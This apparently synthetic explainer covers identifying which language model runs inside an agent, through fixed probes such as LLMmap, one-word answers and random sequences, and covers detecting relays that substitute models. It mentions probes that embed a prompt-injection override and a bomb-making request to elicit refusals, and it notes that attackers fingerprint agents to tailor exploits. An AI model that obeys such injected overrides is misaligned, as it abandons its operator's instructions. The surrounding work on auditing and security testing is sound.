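# Identifying the language model behind an agent's output when system prompts, tool results and retrieved text are mixed in

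## What a model fingerprint is and what an agent adds around the model

Model fingerprinting is the practice of identifying which language model produced some observed behaviour from that behaviour alone. It works because models differ consistently in their wording, in which of several acceptable answers they tend to give, and in the actions they take. Most methods were developed for a simple setting where the observer types a question and reads the model's reply. An agent is a language model inside software that gives it instructions, fetches documents for it, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. This makes the model harder to identify, because each of these leaves traces in what the observer sees, and some of those traces resemble the model's own.

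### Where the differences come from

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It uses everything in its context to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token based on these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. At zero it takes the most likely token, and higher values let it pick less likely ones. The same model can therefore answer the same request differently, so a single reply is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

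The probabilities come from training, and every developer trains on a different mix of text and then tunes the model with different examples and rewards. Good models still agree when a question has one right answer, but nothing makes them agree when many answers would do. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow, twenty times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash picked red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 picked blue every time. The wording of the question matters a good deal. When asked which of six animals is the most iconic symbol of Africa, four models said lion in all twenty trials. When told to choose one African animal from the same six, GPT-5.6-Luna chose the giraffe twenty times, Claude-Sonnet-5 the elephant eighteen times and Gemini-3.7-Flash the zebra seventeen times, while Kimi-K2.6 still chose the lion.

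A fingerprint is a repeatable pattern of this kind. For multiple-choice questions, it is the probability that the model gives each possible answer to each question. An observer estimates those probabilities by asking a known model each question many times, and these samples are the reference. Suppose one model answers red 80% of the time and another 20%. A red answer then favours the first model by four to one. Ratios from separate answers multiply, so three answers with that same ratio, to unrelated questions, favour it by sixty-four to one. Multiplying assumes that the answers are independent once the model is fixed. This assumption is doubtful inside an agent, since one hidden instruction can shift all the answers the same way.

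Nobody plants a fingerprint. A watermark, by contrast, is a signal that an owner inserts on purpose.

Asking a model its name usually fails to identify it. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models ten times each and got the exact identity in 20 of 250 replies, or 8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave its name as gpt-4o-mini all ten times. Some models repeat names from training text that other models wrote. An operator can also instruct the model to give a false name.

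### One request, followed through an agent

In an invented example, a customer named Maria writes to a kitchenware shop to say that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and to ask for her money back.

Maria's message goes first to the harness. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this word for the software that assembles the model's context, offers it tools, runs its tool calls within set permissions and manages when it stops. The harness puts the shop's system prompt at the top of the context, with instructions for the model to call itself Ada, be warm and never discuss which model it is. It also searches the shop's help pages and adds the passage that best matches her message before the model runs.

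Its first output is a tool call, a structured request to look up order 58213. The harness queries the order database, blanks out the card number in the record that comes back, and adds the rest to the context as a tool result. The model reads that and issues a second call, to open a refund. After the harness confirms the refund, the model writes a reply, and the harness adds a footer. Maria receives this:

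> Hi Maria, I'm so sorry about the kettle! You can return goods damaged in transit within 30 days of delivery. Order 58213 arrived on 2 December, so you're well within that, and I've started a refund of £34.00 to your card. Warmly, Ada. Ticket 7741. An automated assistant wrote this message.

| Words in the reply | Where they came from |
|---|---|
| "Hi Maria, I'm so sorry about the kettle!" | The model wrote them; the system prompt asked for warmth |
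| "You can return goods damaged in transit…" | The model copied them from the retrieved help page |
| The order number, the date and the amount | The model copied them from tool results |
| "so you're well within that, and I've started a refund" | The model wrote them |
| "Warmly, Ada" | The system prompt dictated the name and probably the tone |
| The ticket number and the notice about automation | The harness added them after the model had finished |

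About half the words are the model's own, and the system prompt set their tone. Maria also never saw some of the best evidence, which is that the model looked up the order before it promised anything. Another model might have apologised, promised the refund and checked afterwards. Someone running the harness would have that sequence in the trajectory, the ordered record of messages, tool calls, tool results and changes made. But the trajectory mixes sources too, and Wang and colleagues describe the visible trace as a joint product of the model and its execution environment. Other observers see the model's actions without the prose around them, because some commercial serving systems return only the structured action when the model calls a tool, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentProv*.

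### What a probe needs, and what each layer does to it

A probe is a question or task that an observer chooses because models respond to it differently. In *LLMmap*, a tool that identifies models from a few fixed questions, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) look for probes where the average distance between replies, by some chosen measure, is large between different models and small across the possible deployments of the same model.

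A fingerprint is of little use without both properties. "What is two plus two?" gets a stable answer, but every model gives the same one. "What is your name?" distinguishes models well until an operator writes "call yourself Ada". The answer has to vary more between models than between deployments of the same model, and the observer usually cannot see the deployment. Each layer in Maria's example makes answers less stable.

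The system prompt comes first, and the observer may not know there is one. Wang and colleagues' *AgentProv* study compared the token counts that 75 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) reported with the counts that the models' official message format would give. The counts did not match at 44% of the endpoints, and hidden system prompts were among the reasons. A system prompt changes the text without changing the model, so a test that compares text can wrongly report that the model was substituted. The prompt can also leave a recognisable mark of its own. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* reports 98% accuracy at recovering the base model from a conversation, and 91% at telling which of two system prompts was in force. Both marks are in the same words, so even if the model's mark survives the prompt, a reference collected under one prompt also contains some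 of that prompt's mark.

Retrieved text interferes in two ways. Copied sentences carry the style of whoever wrote the help page, and the subject matter in the context can shift unrelated choices. The second effect can occur even without a retrieved document. When Yan and colleagues asked MiniMax-M3 to choose a museum exhibit in a neutral setting, its most common answer was the dinosaur, in 24 of 51 replies. When they asked in the middle of a flight query, it chose something related to space nine times out of ten.

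Harnesses process tool results before passing them to the model, and they do so in different ways. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, found that the harness Hermes Agent masks strings that look like secret keys, keeping the first six characters and the last four, while OpenCode and Claude Code mask nothing. Harnesses also cut long output at different points. Because of these differences, the same model given the same task reads different text depending on the harness. A harness may also add its own text. OpenClaw attaches a notice that outside content is untrusted, and Yan and colleagues suspect that this notice changes the model's answers. With ten answers, they identified Claude-Sonnet-5 every time inside Hermes Agent but only 67.1% of the time inside OpenClaw. With thirty answers, the OpenClaw figure rose to 96.5%.

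Earlier turns in a conversation also affect a model's style, especially if another model wrote them. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) had one model take over a conversation that another had begun, and the second model's replies shifted towards the first's style. When DeepSeek was substituted for Claude Sonnet, a text classifier detected the substitution 97% of the time, but only 72% of the time after such a handover. Tian concludes that a fingerprint is a property of the model and its conversation history together.

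Neither Maria nor the shop can see the software that serves the model, but *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* shows that this software also leaves identifiable traces in the output. At temperature zero, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify every component of the serving system without error. Two honest hosts running identical weights may therefore give distinguishable answers.

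How much a layer interferes with identification depends heavily on which behaviour the observer measures. A harness strongly affects how quickly an agent clicks but has little effect on which animal it says it prefers. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) identified browsing agents from their clicks and timing, but a classifier built on one harness fell to near chance on another. Yan and colleagues used multiple-choice answers instead, and one set of references worked across four harnesses, with 99.7% mean accuracy from thirty answers. Their test had only seven candidate models, which makes high accuracy easier to reach, but the difference between the two results is too large for that to explain.

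### Naming, verifying and recognising a stranger

People use "identify the model" for three jobs that need different evidence.

Closed-set identification means naming a model from a list of candidates. The method scores every candidate and returns the best match. Its usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the best match is correct. Because the method always returns a name, it returns a wrong one when the true model is not on the list, and nothing in the output indicates the error.

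Verifying a claimed model means checking whether the evidence fits that model. The *AgentProv* study treats this as a two-sample test. The starting hypothesis is that the suspect endpoint and a trusted copy of the claimed model select among the same options with the same probabilities. The auditor samples both and rejects the hypothesis if the difference exceeds a threshold, set so that an identical pair fails 5% of the time. The test requires a trusted copy, which is the downloaded weights for an open model or the developer's own service for a closed one. A rejection means that the two behave differently, but it does not identify which model, if any, replaced the claimed one. A long enough system prompt can also cause a rejection. The error to watch for is a false positive, which wrongly flags an honest provider.

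Recognising an unlisted model is the open-set problem, in which "none of these" is a permitted answer. The method declines to name a model when the best match falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more unlisted models but also rejects more known ones. With twenty known models and five unlisted ones, Yan and colleagues detected 79.7% of the unlisted models when they allowed a 1% rejection rate for known models. Allowing 10% raised detection to 94.5% but cut correct identification of the known models from 98.6% to 89.8%. A model that is easy to name when listed can still be hard to detect when unlisted. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' browsing tests, Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to name when it was on the list, but when they left it off, their detector did worse than chance at recognising it as unlisted on three of four task sets.

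Wang and colleagues, who work with coding agents, allow three verdicts when auditing a provider's claim about the model it serves. The agent's behaviour can support the claim, contradict it, or match no registered model closely enough to decide. They also warn that a claim may concern a model family, one version, an endpoint or the routing of a single request, and that evidence at one of these levels does not prove a claim at another.

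### Who needs the answer

Buyers are the largest group. Many reach models through a relay, a reseller that passes requests to a model provider and returns the replies, often at a discount or in places the provider does not serve. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains why buyers cannot see what the relay does. The request is encrypted between the buyer and the relay and between the relay and the provider, but the relay decrypts it in between. The relay can then change the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer, and it also controls the model name and usage figures that the buyer receives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* uses the term "model substitution" for the resulting problem, in which a provider secretly serves a different, usually cheaper, model from the one the customer paid for.

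Security testers and criminals both want to know which model an agent uses because attacks that exploit one version's weaknesses work better than generic ones. Investigators want to know after an AI agent has broken into a system. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues cite a campaign in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, could name both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent) because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed. A more careful attacker leaves only the requests and commands that reached the victim's machine.

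*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) is the source of the most quoted figure on relays, that 11 of 24 endpoints (45.8%) failed identity verification. The study, carried out between September and December 2025, identified 17 relay services that 187 academic papers had used, then tested three of them in depth, with eight models at each. An endpoint failed if its answers to the LLMmap questions matched some other model better than the advertised one. The researchers also tested the procedure on six endpoints they built themselves, three serving the advertised model and three serving substitutes. It wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false alarm rate, fewer than one of the 11 failures would be a false alarm. However, a relay that wraps the right model in its own instructions might well fail more often than the researchers' endpoints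 that served the advertised model.

The figure covers 24 endpoints at three services and shouldn't be read as the share of relays that cheat. Some of the individual matches may also be wrong. Four of the eleven point to a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 where the customer had ordered GPT-5-mini. One relay charged about seven times the official rate for the older Gemini it advertised, so it could have served a newer one at a profit, but the test may also have confused related models. At two relays, endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. The study suggests that a substitute can keep pace with the claimed model on standard tests, but that is hard to believe here because Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.3% on the same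 test when the researchers ran it by itself. The endpoints were probably running something else, and GLM-4-9B was just the closest match on the list. The failed check is therefore decent evidence that these endpoints differed from the official GPT-5, but it doesn't reliably identify the replacement.

A fingerprint match can also be misleading. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its advertised identity at all three relays, but its accuracy on medical exam questions averaged 37.0% there, compared with 83.8% at the official service. The researchers guess that the relays served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short.

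Wu and colleagues have since tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, comparing their answers to knowledge questions with fresh official answers. They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The link with price is suggestive at best, because they chose the relays by availability and a gap this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. *Real Money, Fake Models* found no link with price. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 relay-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a flag. They do not try to identify which model was running. Their method detects differences in accuracy, which altered instructions or cached answers could also cause.

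### What the observer can see

The choice of method depends mostly on access. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues distinguish between controlling what the model is asked and seeing what it produces. A buyer testing a relay can do both. Someone reading saved conversations can see the replies but can't control the prompts. A developer running a coding agent on their own machine can set the task and record the whole trajectory, even though the model runs on a remote server.

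The owner of a website or server that an agent visits has the least evidence: page requests, clicks, form entries and perhaps commands. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues call this setting blind because the observer sees only the effects of the agent's actions. But the owner controls the site and can require the agent to answer a question before continuing. Yan and colleagues did this by disguising their multiple-choice questions as a check for bots.

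| What the observer has | Typical observer | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the questions and sight of the replies | Buyer testing a relay; security tester at a chat window | Fixed test questions, or a statistical comparison with a trusted copy |
| Sight of the replies only | Reader of saved conversations | Classifier trained on writing style |
| Full local trajectory | Developer running a coding agent | Set tasks, scored on how the agent checks, retries and edits |
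| Only the effects on a server | Website owner; investigator of an attack | Patterns in actions and timing, or questions built into the service |

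## Questioning the agent with fixed test questions

An observer who can type to an agent and read its replies can ask it questions they have already asked a set of known models, then see which model's answers are most similar to the agent's. At Maria's kettle shop, this would mean opening the chat window and asking Ada questions unrelated to kettles. The observer needs no access to the harness, but researchers developed most of these methods on models with little or no harness.

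### How LLMmap chooses its questions

Most later papers compare their methods with LLMmap, which Pasquini and colleagues released in 2024 and published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They started with about 50 questions, writing some by hand and using ChatGPT to generate others from those examples.

Many of the questions are about the model itself. Models often make up the answers, but a made-up answer still helps identify a model that gives it consistently. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, identifies itself as GPT-4, whereas the larger Phi-3-medium correctly identifies itself as Phi. Other questions are harmful requests, which developers train models to refuse regardless of the system prompt. The wording of the refusal differs between models. Sending a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish shows which language a model defaults to.

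Some test questions include a prompt injection, text that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Adding the injection raised identification accuracy by 4% on a question about who created the model. It made little difference when the question was a harmful request, because models refuse those with or without it.

A greedy search then cut the pool to eight. Starting from an empty list, it trains a classifier for each question that could be added next, keeps the question that raises accuracy most, and repeats. This works better than taking the eight questions that are most accurate on their own, because two of those may separate the same models, while a weaker question may separate a pair that no other question does. Four of the final eight are about the model itself: who created it, which model it is, how large its training set is and when its data ends. The rest are a request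 for bomb-making instructions, a true-or-false question about climate change, a question about whether 9/11 was real, and the mixed greeting.

### How LLMmap turns replies into a name

The observer sends all eight questions and collects the replies. A text-embedding model converts each question and each reply into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers in which texts with similar meaning get similar values. A small neural network then combines the eight question-reply pairs into a single vector of 384 numbers, the agent's signature. Including the questions as well as the replies helps the network handle paraphrased questions.

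There are two versions. The closed-set version has a final layer that assigns the signature to one of 42 models. The open-set version compares the signature with stored templates, one for each known model, and names the model with the closest template. To make this comparison work, Pasquini and colleagues trained the network on pairs of signatures, moving them closer together if they came from the same model in different set-ups and further apart if they came from different models. A template is the average of a model's signatures over several set-ups, so a user can add a new model without retraining.

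The variety of those set-ups was meant to make LLMmap robust. Each one simulates an application with a randomly drawn temperature, a penalty on repeated words and one of 60 system prompts. Some also simulate retrieval by adding four to six random passages from a question-answering dataset to the context. Some use a chain-of-thought template, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. The researchers collected replies from every model in 75 set-ups. They kept half the system prompts and templates out of training and used them for testing.

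The simulation covered system prompts much better than it covered agents. Four in five set-ups had neither retrieval nor chain-of-thought, because applications that used either were rare at the time, and none of the set-ups called tools.

The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. It reached 90% with the first three questions, and accuracy levelled off after eight. Its weakest result was about 85% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model. The open-set version scored 91% on models from its training data and 81% on models for which it had only a template. The 81% figure is more useful because new models appear faster than anyone retrains the network.

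These results are from 2024, when the strongest of the 42 candidates were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only six of the candidates were closed models. The eight questions suited those 42 models, and a different list might suit current ones better. Special questions aren't essential, since LLMmap still reached 90% with 30 everyday instructions drawn at random, such as recommending a film.

Fine-tuning can change a model's signature, so an agent built on a heavily fine-tuned model may match the wrong template even if the original model is on the list. Pasquini and colleagues compared five fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the original. A version with its refusals removed kept nearly the same signature. A medical version's signature changed the most, and its output now included the claim that OpenAI made it.

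### LLMmap inside three working agents

In *From Lab to Wild*, Siposova (2026) tested how well LLMmap works on real agent software. Siposova works for Lasso Security, which sells security products for AI applications and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The test used three applications: a customer-service chatbot that can look up orders and process refunds, an email assistant, and a research assistant that searches the web and a knowledge base. Each ran on thirteen models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and six versions of Llama. All thirteen were old by the time of the test in May 2026.

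Siposova ran every combination in four configurations, with 39 trials in each. The bare configuration calls the model directly, with no system prompt or tools. The default one is the application as it ships. A third includes an instruction for the agent to reply only in German. The restrictive one includes instructions for the model to follow a rigid output format, call a tool on every turn and refuse to identify itself.

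| Configuration | Exact model | Exact model or right family | Exact model in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Default agent | 51.3% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| German replies | 38.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Restrictive prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% | 35.9% |

With the default agent, LLMmap identified the right family just as often as with the bare model, and the ten-point drop in exact matches may be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 2.6-point gain to a 23.1-point loss). The restrictive prompt clearly reduced accuracy compared with both the bare model and the default agent. The drop from the bare model for German was significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after Siposova corrected for multiple comparisons.

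These samples are small. The bare configuration contains no application, so its 39 trials are presumably three runs of the same thirteen models rather than 39 independent tests. Nearly half of the models are versions of Llama, which are easy to mistake for one another.

Accuracy on bare models was also unexpectedly low in Siposova's test, at 61.5%. LLMmap's published open-set scores for the same thirteen models average about 89%, and this gap is far larger than any change the default agent caused. Siposova describes the published scores as measurements on raw models, but they came from simulated applications with system prompts, which ought to make identification harder. One possible reason for the gap is that LLMmap's templates average over many system prompts, while the bare models had none. Another is that all the models came through a single hosting platform, which may have served them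 differently. Users of LLMmap should measure its accuracy on known models in their own conditions before trusting the published figure.

The test also doesn't show which part of an agent makes identification harder. Siposova never varied tools, retrieval, memory and framework separately, and the restrictive prompt combines three changes. The ban on self-identification probably matters a lot, because half of LLMmap's questions are about the model itself. A rigid format would also remove much of the style from the other replies. In German, the weak point is probably the small network, which learned from replies to mostly English questions, while the embedding model beneath it handles many languages.

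### When the confidence scores stop working

A tool that is often wrong can still be useful if users can tell when to doubt it. With LLMmap, users can check the distance between the agent's signature and the nearest template, and the gap between the nearest and second-nearest templates.

Both worked for the bare model and the default agent. In the default agent, the median gap was 13.7 when LLMmap was right and 4.7 when it was wrong. Siposova suggests discarding any answer with a gap below 5, which would remove at least half of the wrong answers in those two configurations.

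Neither signal separated right answers from wrong ones in German or under the restrictive prompt. Under the restrictive prompt, the median gap was larger for the wrong answers. That configuration produced only seven correct answers, too few to rule out a weak signal, but a user could not have picked them out from the scores. Siposova did not test LLMmap's separate detector, which is designed for models missing from its database and may or may not flag a model in the database that behaves oddly.

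For the default agent, the top-five list contained the right model in about three quarters of trials, which is often enough to be useful for planning a follow-up test. Under the restrictive prompt, it contained the right model in just over a third of trials.

### Letting another model ask the questions

A popular alternative to a fixed list of questions is to have a language model interrogate the agent with questions of its own and reason about the answers. Siposova tried this on the same applications and models. The interrogator named the exact model in 7.7% of trials with the default agent and 2.6% under the restrictive prompt. Guessing at random from the list of thirteen models would also be right 7.7% of the time, although the interrogator did not have that list.

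The interrogator guessed Claude or GPT in 86% of trials. Only two of its 78 guesses were Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Mixtral, even though those models made up most of the test set. Siposova attributes this to the interrogator favouring the families most common in its own training data. This was a single set-up, and a better interrogator might do better, but anyone using one should test it on models it is unlikely to guess, because an interrogator that always answers "GPT" will look accurate whenever the agent runs on GPT.

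### One-word answers

LLMmap analyzes whole sentences, and a system prompt can change their tone, length and language. One-word answers leave less to change, and the observer can easily count them and compare their frequencies directly, without an embedding model.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models to pick a random number, letter, word, colour, animal or city, to flip a coin, and to name a favourite number and colour. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages, and most models answered each of the forty combinations thirty times. Collecting the answers cost $34.44. The models' random picks were far from random. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, Llama 3.3 most often returned 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time.

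To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies for one question and M is the average of P and Q, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)],

where each sum runs over all the answers a. The result is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the models never give the same answer. A model that always says 42 and one that always says 47 are at distance 1 on that question.

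When distances were averaged over all the questions, the median was 0.14 between two halves of the same model's answers, 0.23 between the same model's answers at two different hosts, and 0.46 between two different models' answers. Bruckner then tested claims of the form "this is model X" by accepting a claim if the distance was below a threshold. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. With only eight of the forty combinations, the error rate was 10.6%.

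The 7.3% figure applies to favourable conditions, because the answers compared for true claims came from a single collection run. Accuracy fell when the reference came from another host. Naming the model was also harder than verifying a claim about it. The nearest neighbour belonged to the right family only 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, gets much better results at naming the exact model. The questions are of the form "Name a bird" or "Name a villain", and the reference for each of 94 models is a count of its answers over repeated runs. The method scores each candidate by how likely it was to give the observed answers. For one answer a to one question, the score is

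log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)],

where n is how often the candidate gave that answer in its reference runs, N is the number of those runs, and V is one more than the number of different answers that all the models gave. The scores for separate questions add up, and the highest total wins.

Suppose the agent answers "petrichor" when asked for a smell, with N = 8 and V = 20. A candidate that produced "petrichor" in seven of its eight runs has an estimated probability of 7.1/10, or 71%, while one that never produced it has 0.1/10, or 1%. This answer therefore favours the first candidate by 71 to 1. The added 0.1 prevents one unexpected answer from ruling out a candidate.

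Forty such answers were enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time, but accuracy depended heavily on the scoring rule. On the same kind of data, picking the candidate with the smallest Jensen–Shannon distance gave 65%, and counting matches with each candidate's most common answer gave 76%. One answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution, so an observer with few answers should score likelihoods. Distances make more sense when each question is repeated many times.

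The choice of questions matters too. Ten questions chosen by a greedy search, with two answers each, gave 81%, while ten random ones gave 67.5%. But two searches on different halves of the data agreed on only four of their first ten questions, so no particular list is special. Parikh did not test whether the method can recognise a model missing from the references.

### How system prompts shift one-word answers

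Bruckner's results do not establish how well these probes work inside an agent. In that study, the tester wrote a system prompt requiring a one-word answer, set the temperature and turned off reasoning. Someone using a chat window can't control any of these. They also have to start a new conversation each time they repeat a question, because otherwise the model can see its earlier answers and may avoid repeating them.

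Parikh tested system prompts on 14 of the models and 31 of the questions. The references came from models with no system prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the method picked the right model from all 94 candidates.

| Questions and answers to each | No system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, 2 answers | 66% | 60% | 56% |
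| 20 questions, 2 answers | 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 31 questions, 2 answers | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, 4 answers | 100% | 94% | 91% |

Even a bland one-sentence system prompt lowers identification accuracy, and one that gives the assistant a name lowers it more. Collecting extra answers recovers most of the lost accuracy. But the prompts tested were one line long, and a working agent's instructions can run to thousands of tokens.

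*We Fed Claude Code's System Prompt to GPT*, a blog post by the slide-software company Tosea.ai, gives the best available hint about how long prompts affect answers. The company put the real system prompts of two coding agents before questions with one-word answers and measured how much the answers changed. OpenAI's 3,252-token Codex prompt shifted GPT-5.5's answers by 0.16 on Bruckner's scale. The 6,651-token Claude Code prompt shifted them by 0.46, about the typical distance between two different models. With the Claude Code prompt, GPT-5.5 named blue as its random colour in all forty trials.

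Length alone may cause a shift. With 3,240 tokens of meaningless filler above the question, GPT-5.5 shifted by 0.36, and the random number it usually gave changed from 47 to 42. The same filler barely affected GPT-4o-mini.

These figures are preliminary and need follow-up. The first experiment covered only two models and four questions. The captured Claude Code prompt also included a user's language preference, which probably explains why GPT-5.5 named most of its animals in Chinese. The comparison with Bruckner's scale is loose because the average distance depends on which questions are included and how many samples there are. A model that has moved 0.46 from its own reference would fail a test of its claimed identity, but it has not necessarily moved closer to any other model's reference, so a method that picks the nearest candidate might still name it correctly.

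The post's most useful suggestion is to choose questions whose answers differ between models but change little under different prompts. Asking for a random number from 1 to 10 gave answers that hardly shifted between prompts, but the question is useless because every model answers 7. Asking for a random word separated the models best, but its answers also shifted most. The best compromise was a number from 1 to 100, and the next best was a letter. When the testers dropped the most prompt-sensitive questions and kept number, letter and animal, false alarms under harmless hidden prompts fell from 25% to 8%, and the test still caught about 95% of impostors. In a second experiment, the method failed for all three models when they were instructed to answer uniformly at random.

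Parikh's results and Yan and colleagues' tests inside real harnesses both show that extra answers recover most of the lost accuracy. Neither study covers every kind of prompt, but collecting more answers is the remedy with the best evidence.

### Random sequences

An observer can ask for one long string of random symbols instead of many single words. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) reports 92.7% accuracy in distinguishing among 51 models from a single reply containing 294 integers. This would suit an agent that limits the number of messages, if it agrees to print the integers. A shop assistant instructed to discuss only customers' purchases may refuse.

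Researchers disagree about how much a longer reply helps. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) also use random digits and strings, and conclude that evidence builds up across separate queries, not within one long response. *One Sequence Is Enough* found gains from both longer sequences and additional replies. Separate queries are therefore the safer choice where the agent allows them.

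In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) took on the harder task of identifying the configuration as well as the model. They varied the temperature, system prompt and numerical precision of the weights across 25 open models, producing 237 combinations. They asked each combination for random sequences of two symbols and computed 57 statistics on them, many from a standard test suite for random-number generators. With 32 replies, they identified the exact combination 77% of the time. LLMmap, retrained for the same task, was right at most 33% of the time, as expected for a method designed to ignore configuration.

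Richardeau and colleagues misidentified the underlying model only 1% as often as random guessing would, but the system prompt 25% as often. So the sequences are strong evidence of the model and weaker evidence of its instructions. However, they tested with the same four system prompts that were in their references, and an observer facing an unknown prompt has no such reference. The method did badly on unfamiliar combinations. It flagged 41% of them, and most of its flags were false alarms.

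If an agent can run code, it may use a random-number generator when asked for a random sequence, and the observer then samples the generator instead of the model. A sequence that passes every randomness test is a warning sign of this. Richardeau and colleagues expect such tool use to stay visible to users, which may be true for users of a coding assistant but not for a customer at a chat window.

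### Same model or same instructions?

In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) treat identifying the model and identifying its instructions as separate tasks. They first ask which base model is running, a task they call "attribution". They then ask whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt. Their terms can be confusing because they use "fingerprinting" only for this second task.

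They use no fixed questions, and instead have a small model, Qwen-4B-Instruct, play an ordinary customer or negotiator and steer the conversation through a set topic. An operator reading the logs would have trouble noticing this, but could easily spot LLMmap's odd questions. Bhardwaj and Mishra's *Invisible Traces* (2025) proposes combining fixed questions with a classifier for ordinary output.

A simple classifier was enough to identify the base model. It counts words and short runs of characters, adds features such as punctuation and message length, and picks one of six models. It achieved the 98% accuracy mentioned earlier and distinguished GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time. But choosing among six candidates is an easy test, and the cross-validation apparently mixed conversations from the same system prompts into training and test data. The result is therefore weak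 evidence of how the classifier would perform on a prompt it has never seen. The approach also needs a lot of data, about 1,000 labelled conversations for each pairing of model and prompt.

Building a reference for every prompt in use is therefore impractical, so White and colleagues trained a neural network to read two transcripts together and judge whether they came from the same agent. They trained it on fifteen system prompts and tested it on five others. The two agents in every "different" pair shared a base model and differed only in their instructions.

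They report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" pair scores higher than a randomly chosen "different" pair. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with fifty conversations from each agent. With one pair, the method recognised 37% of matching agents and wrongly linked 9.5% of different ones; with fifty from each, it recognised 76% and wrongly linked 7.3%. A single pair of chats is therefore poor evidence that two scam accounts share an operator, and fifty from each account are much better evidence if an investigator can get them.

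The method also worked on deployed systems. For five airlines' chat assistants, with company names removed and destinations disguised, the AUC was 0.87 with one pair and 0.93 with fifty. Those assistants may well run on different base models, which would make them easier to tell apart than agents that differ only in their prompts. On conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.81 after the researchers removed messages that the same account had repeated across chats. The network also did worse on the later turns of long conversations.

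How much a system prompt affects the answers depends on the question. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared answers under an original prompt, a paraphrased copy and an unrelated prompt, with the aim of detecting stolen prompts. The choice of prompt explained 24% of the variation in the answers on average, but 43% for school mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning, and under 2% for multiple-choice knowledge questions. One-word preference questions are better than these knowledge questions for identifying the model regardless of its prompt, because good models mostly give the same answers to the knowledge questions.

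Short answers are a poor choice for recognising the instructions, and a small change can defeat the comparison. On a task with brief, structured answers, Chen and colleagues recognised a copied prompt almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). After they added one sentence asking for a formal tone, the AUC fell to 0.55, barely better than guessing.

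## Verifying a claimed model when the provider adds a hidden system prompt

Suppose Maria's kettle shop buys its model through a relay that advertises GPT-5.4. The shop only has to check this one claim, so it can send the same requests to the relay and to OpenAI and compare the answers. But the relay may put its own system prompt ahead of the shop's, and Parikh's results show that even one sentence there shifts a model's answers. If the answers differ, the relay could be running a different model or the same model with extra instructions.

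### Comparing two samples of text

The usual approach is to compare the suspect endpoint with a trusted reference using a two-sample test. A good test needs a low false-positive rate, usually set at 5%, and high power, which is the share of real differences it catches.

A test that rejects the claimed model because of a hidden system prompt is statistically correct, since the prompt changes the replies. But a customer who takes the rejection as proof that the provider swapped models will wrongly accuse a provider that is serving the model it claimed.

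The best-known test of this kind is Model Equality Testing, or MET. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, had both endpoints continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, about ten times each. To compare two replies, MET lines them up and counts the positions where they have the same character (or the same token, if the endpoint returns tokens). This count is the Hamming kernel, k. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is

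MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(suspect, suspect) − 2 × average k(reference, suspect),

where each average runs over pairs of replies to the same passage. If the endpoints behave identically, replies match across endpoints about as often as within one endpoint, and the result is close to zero.

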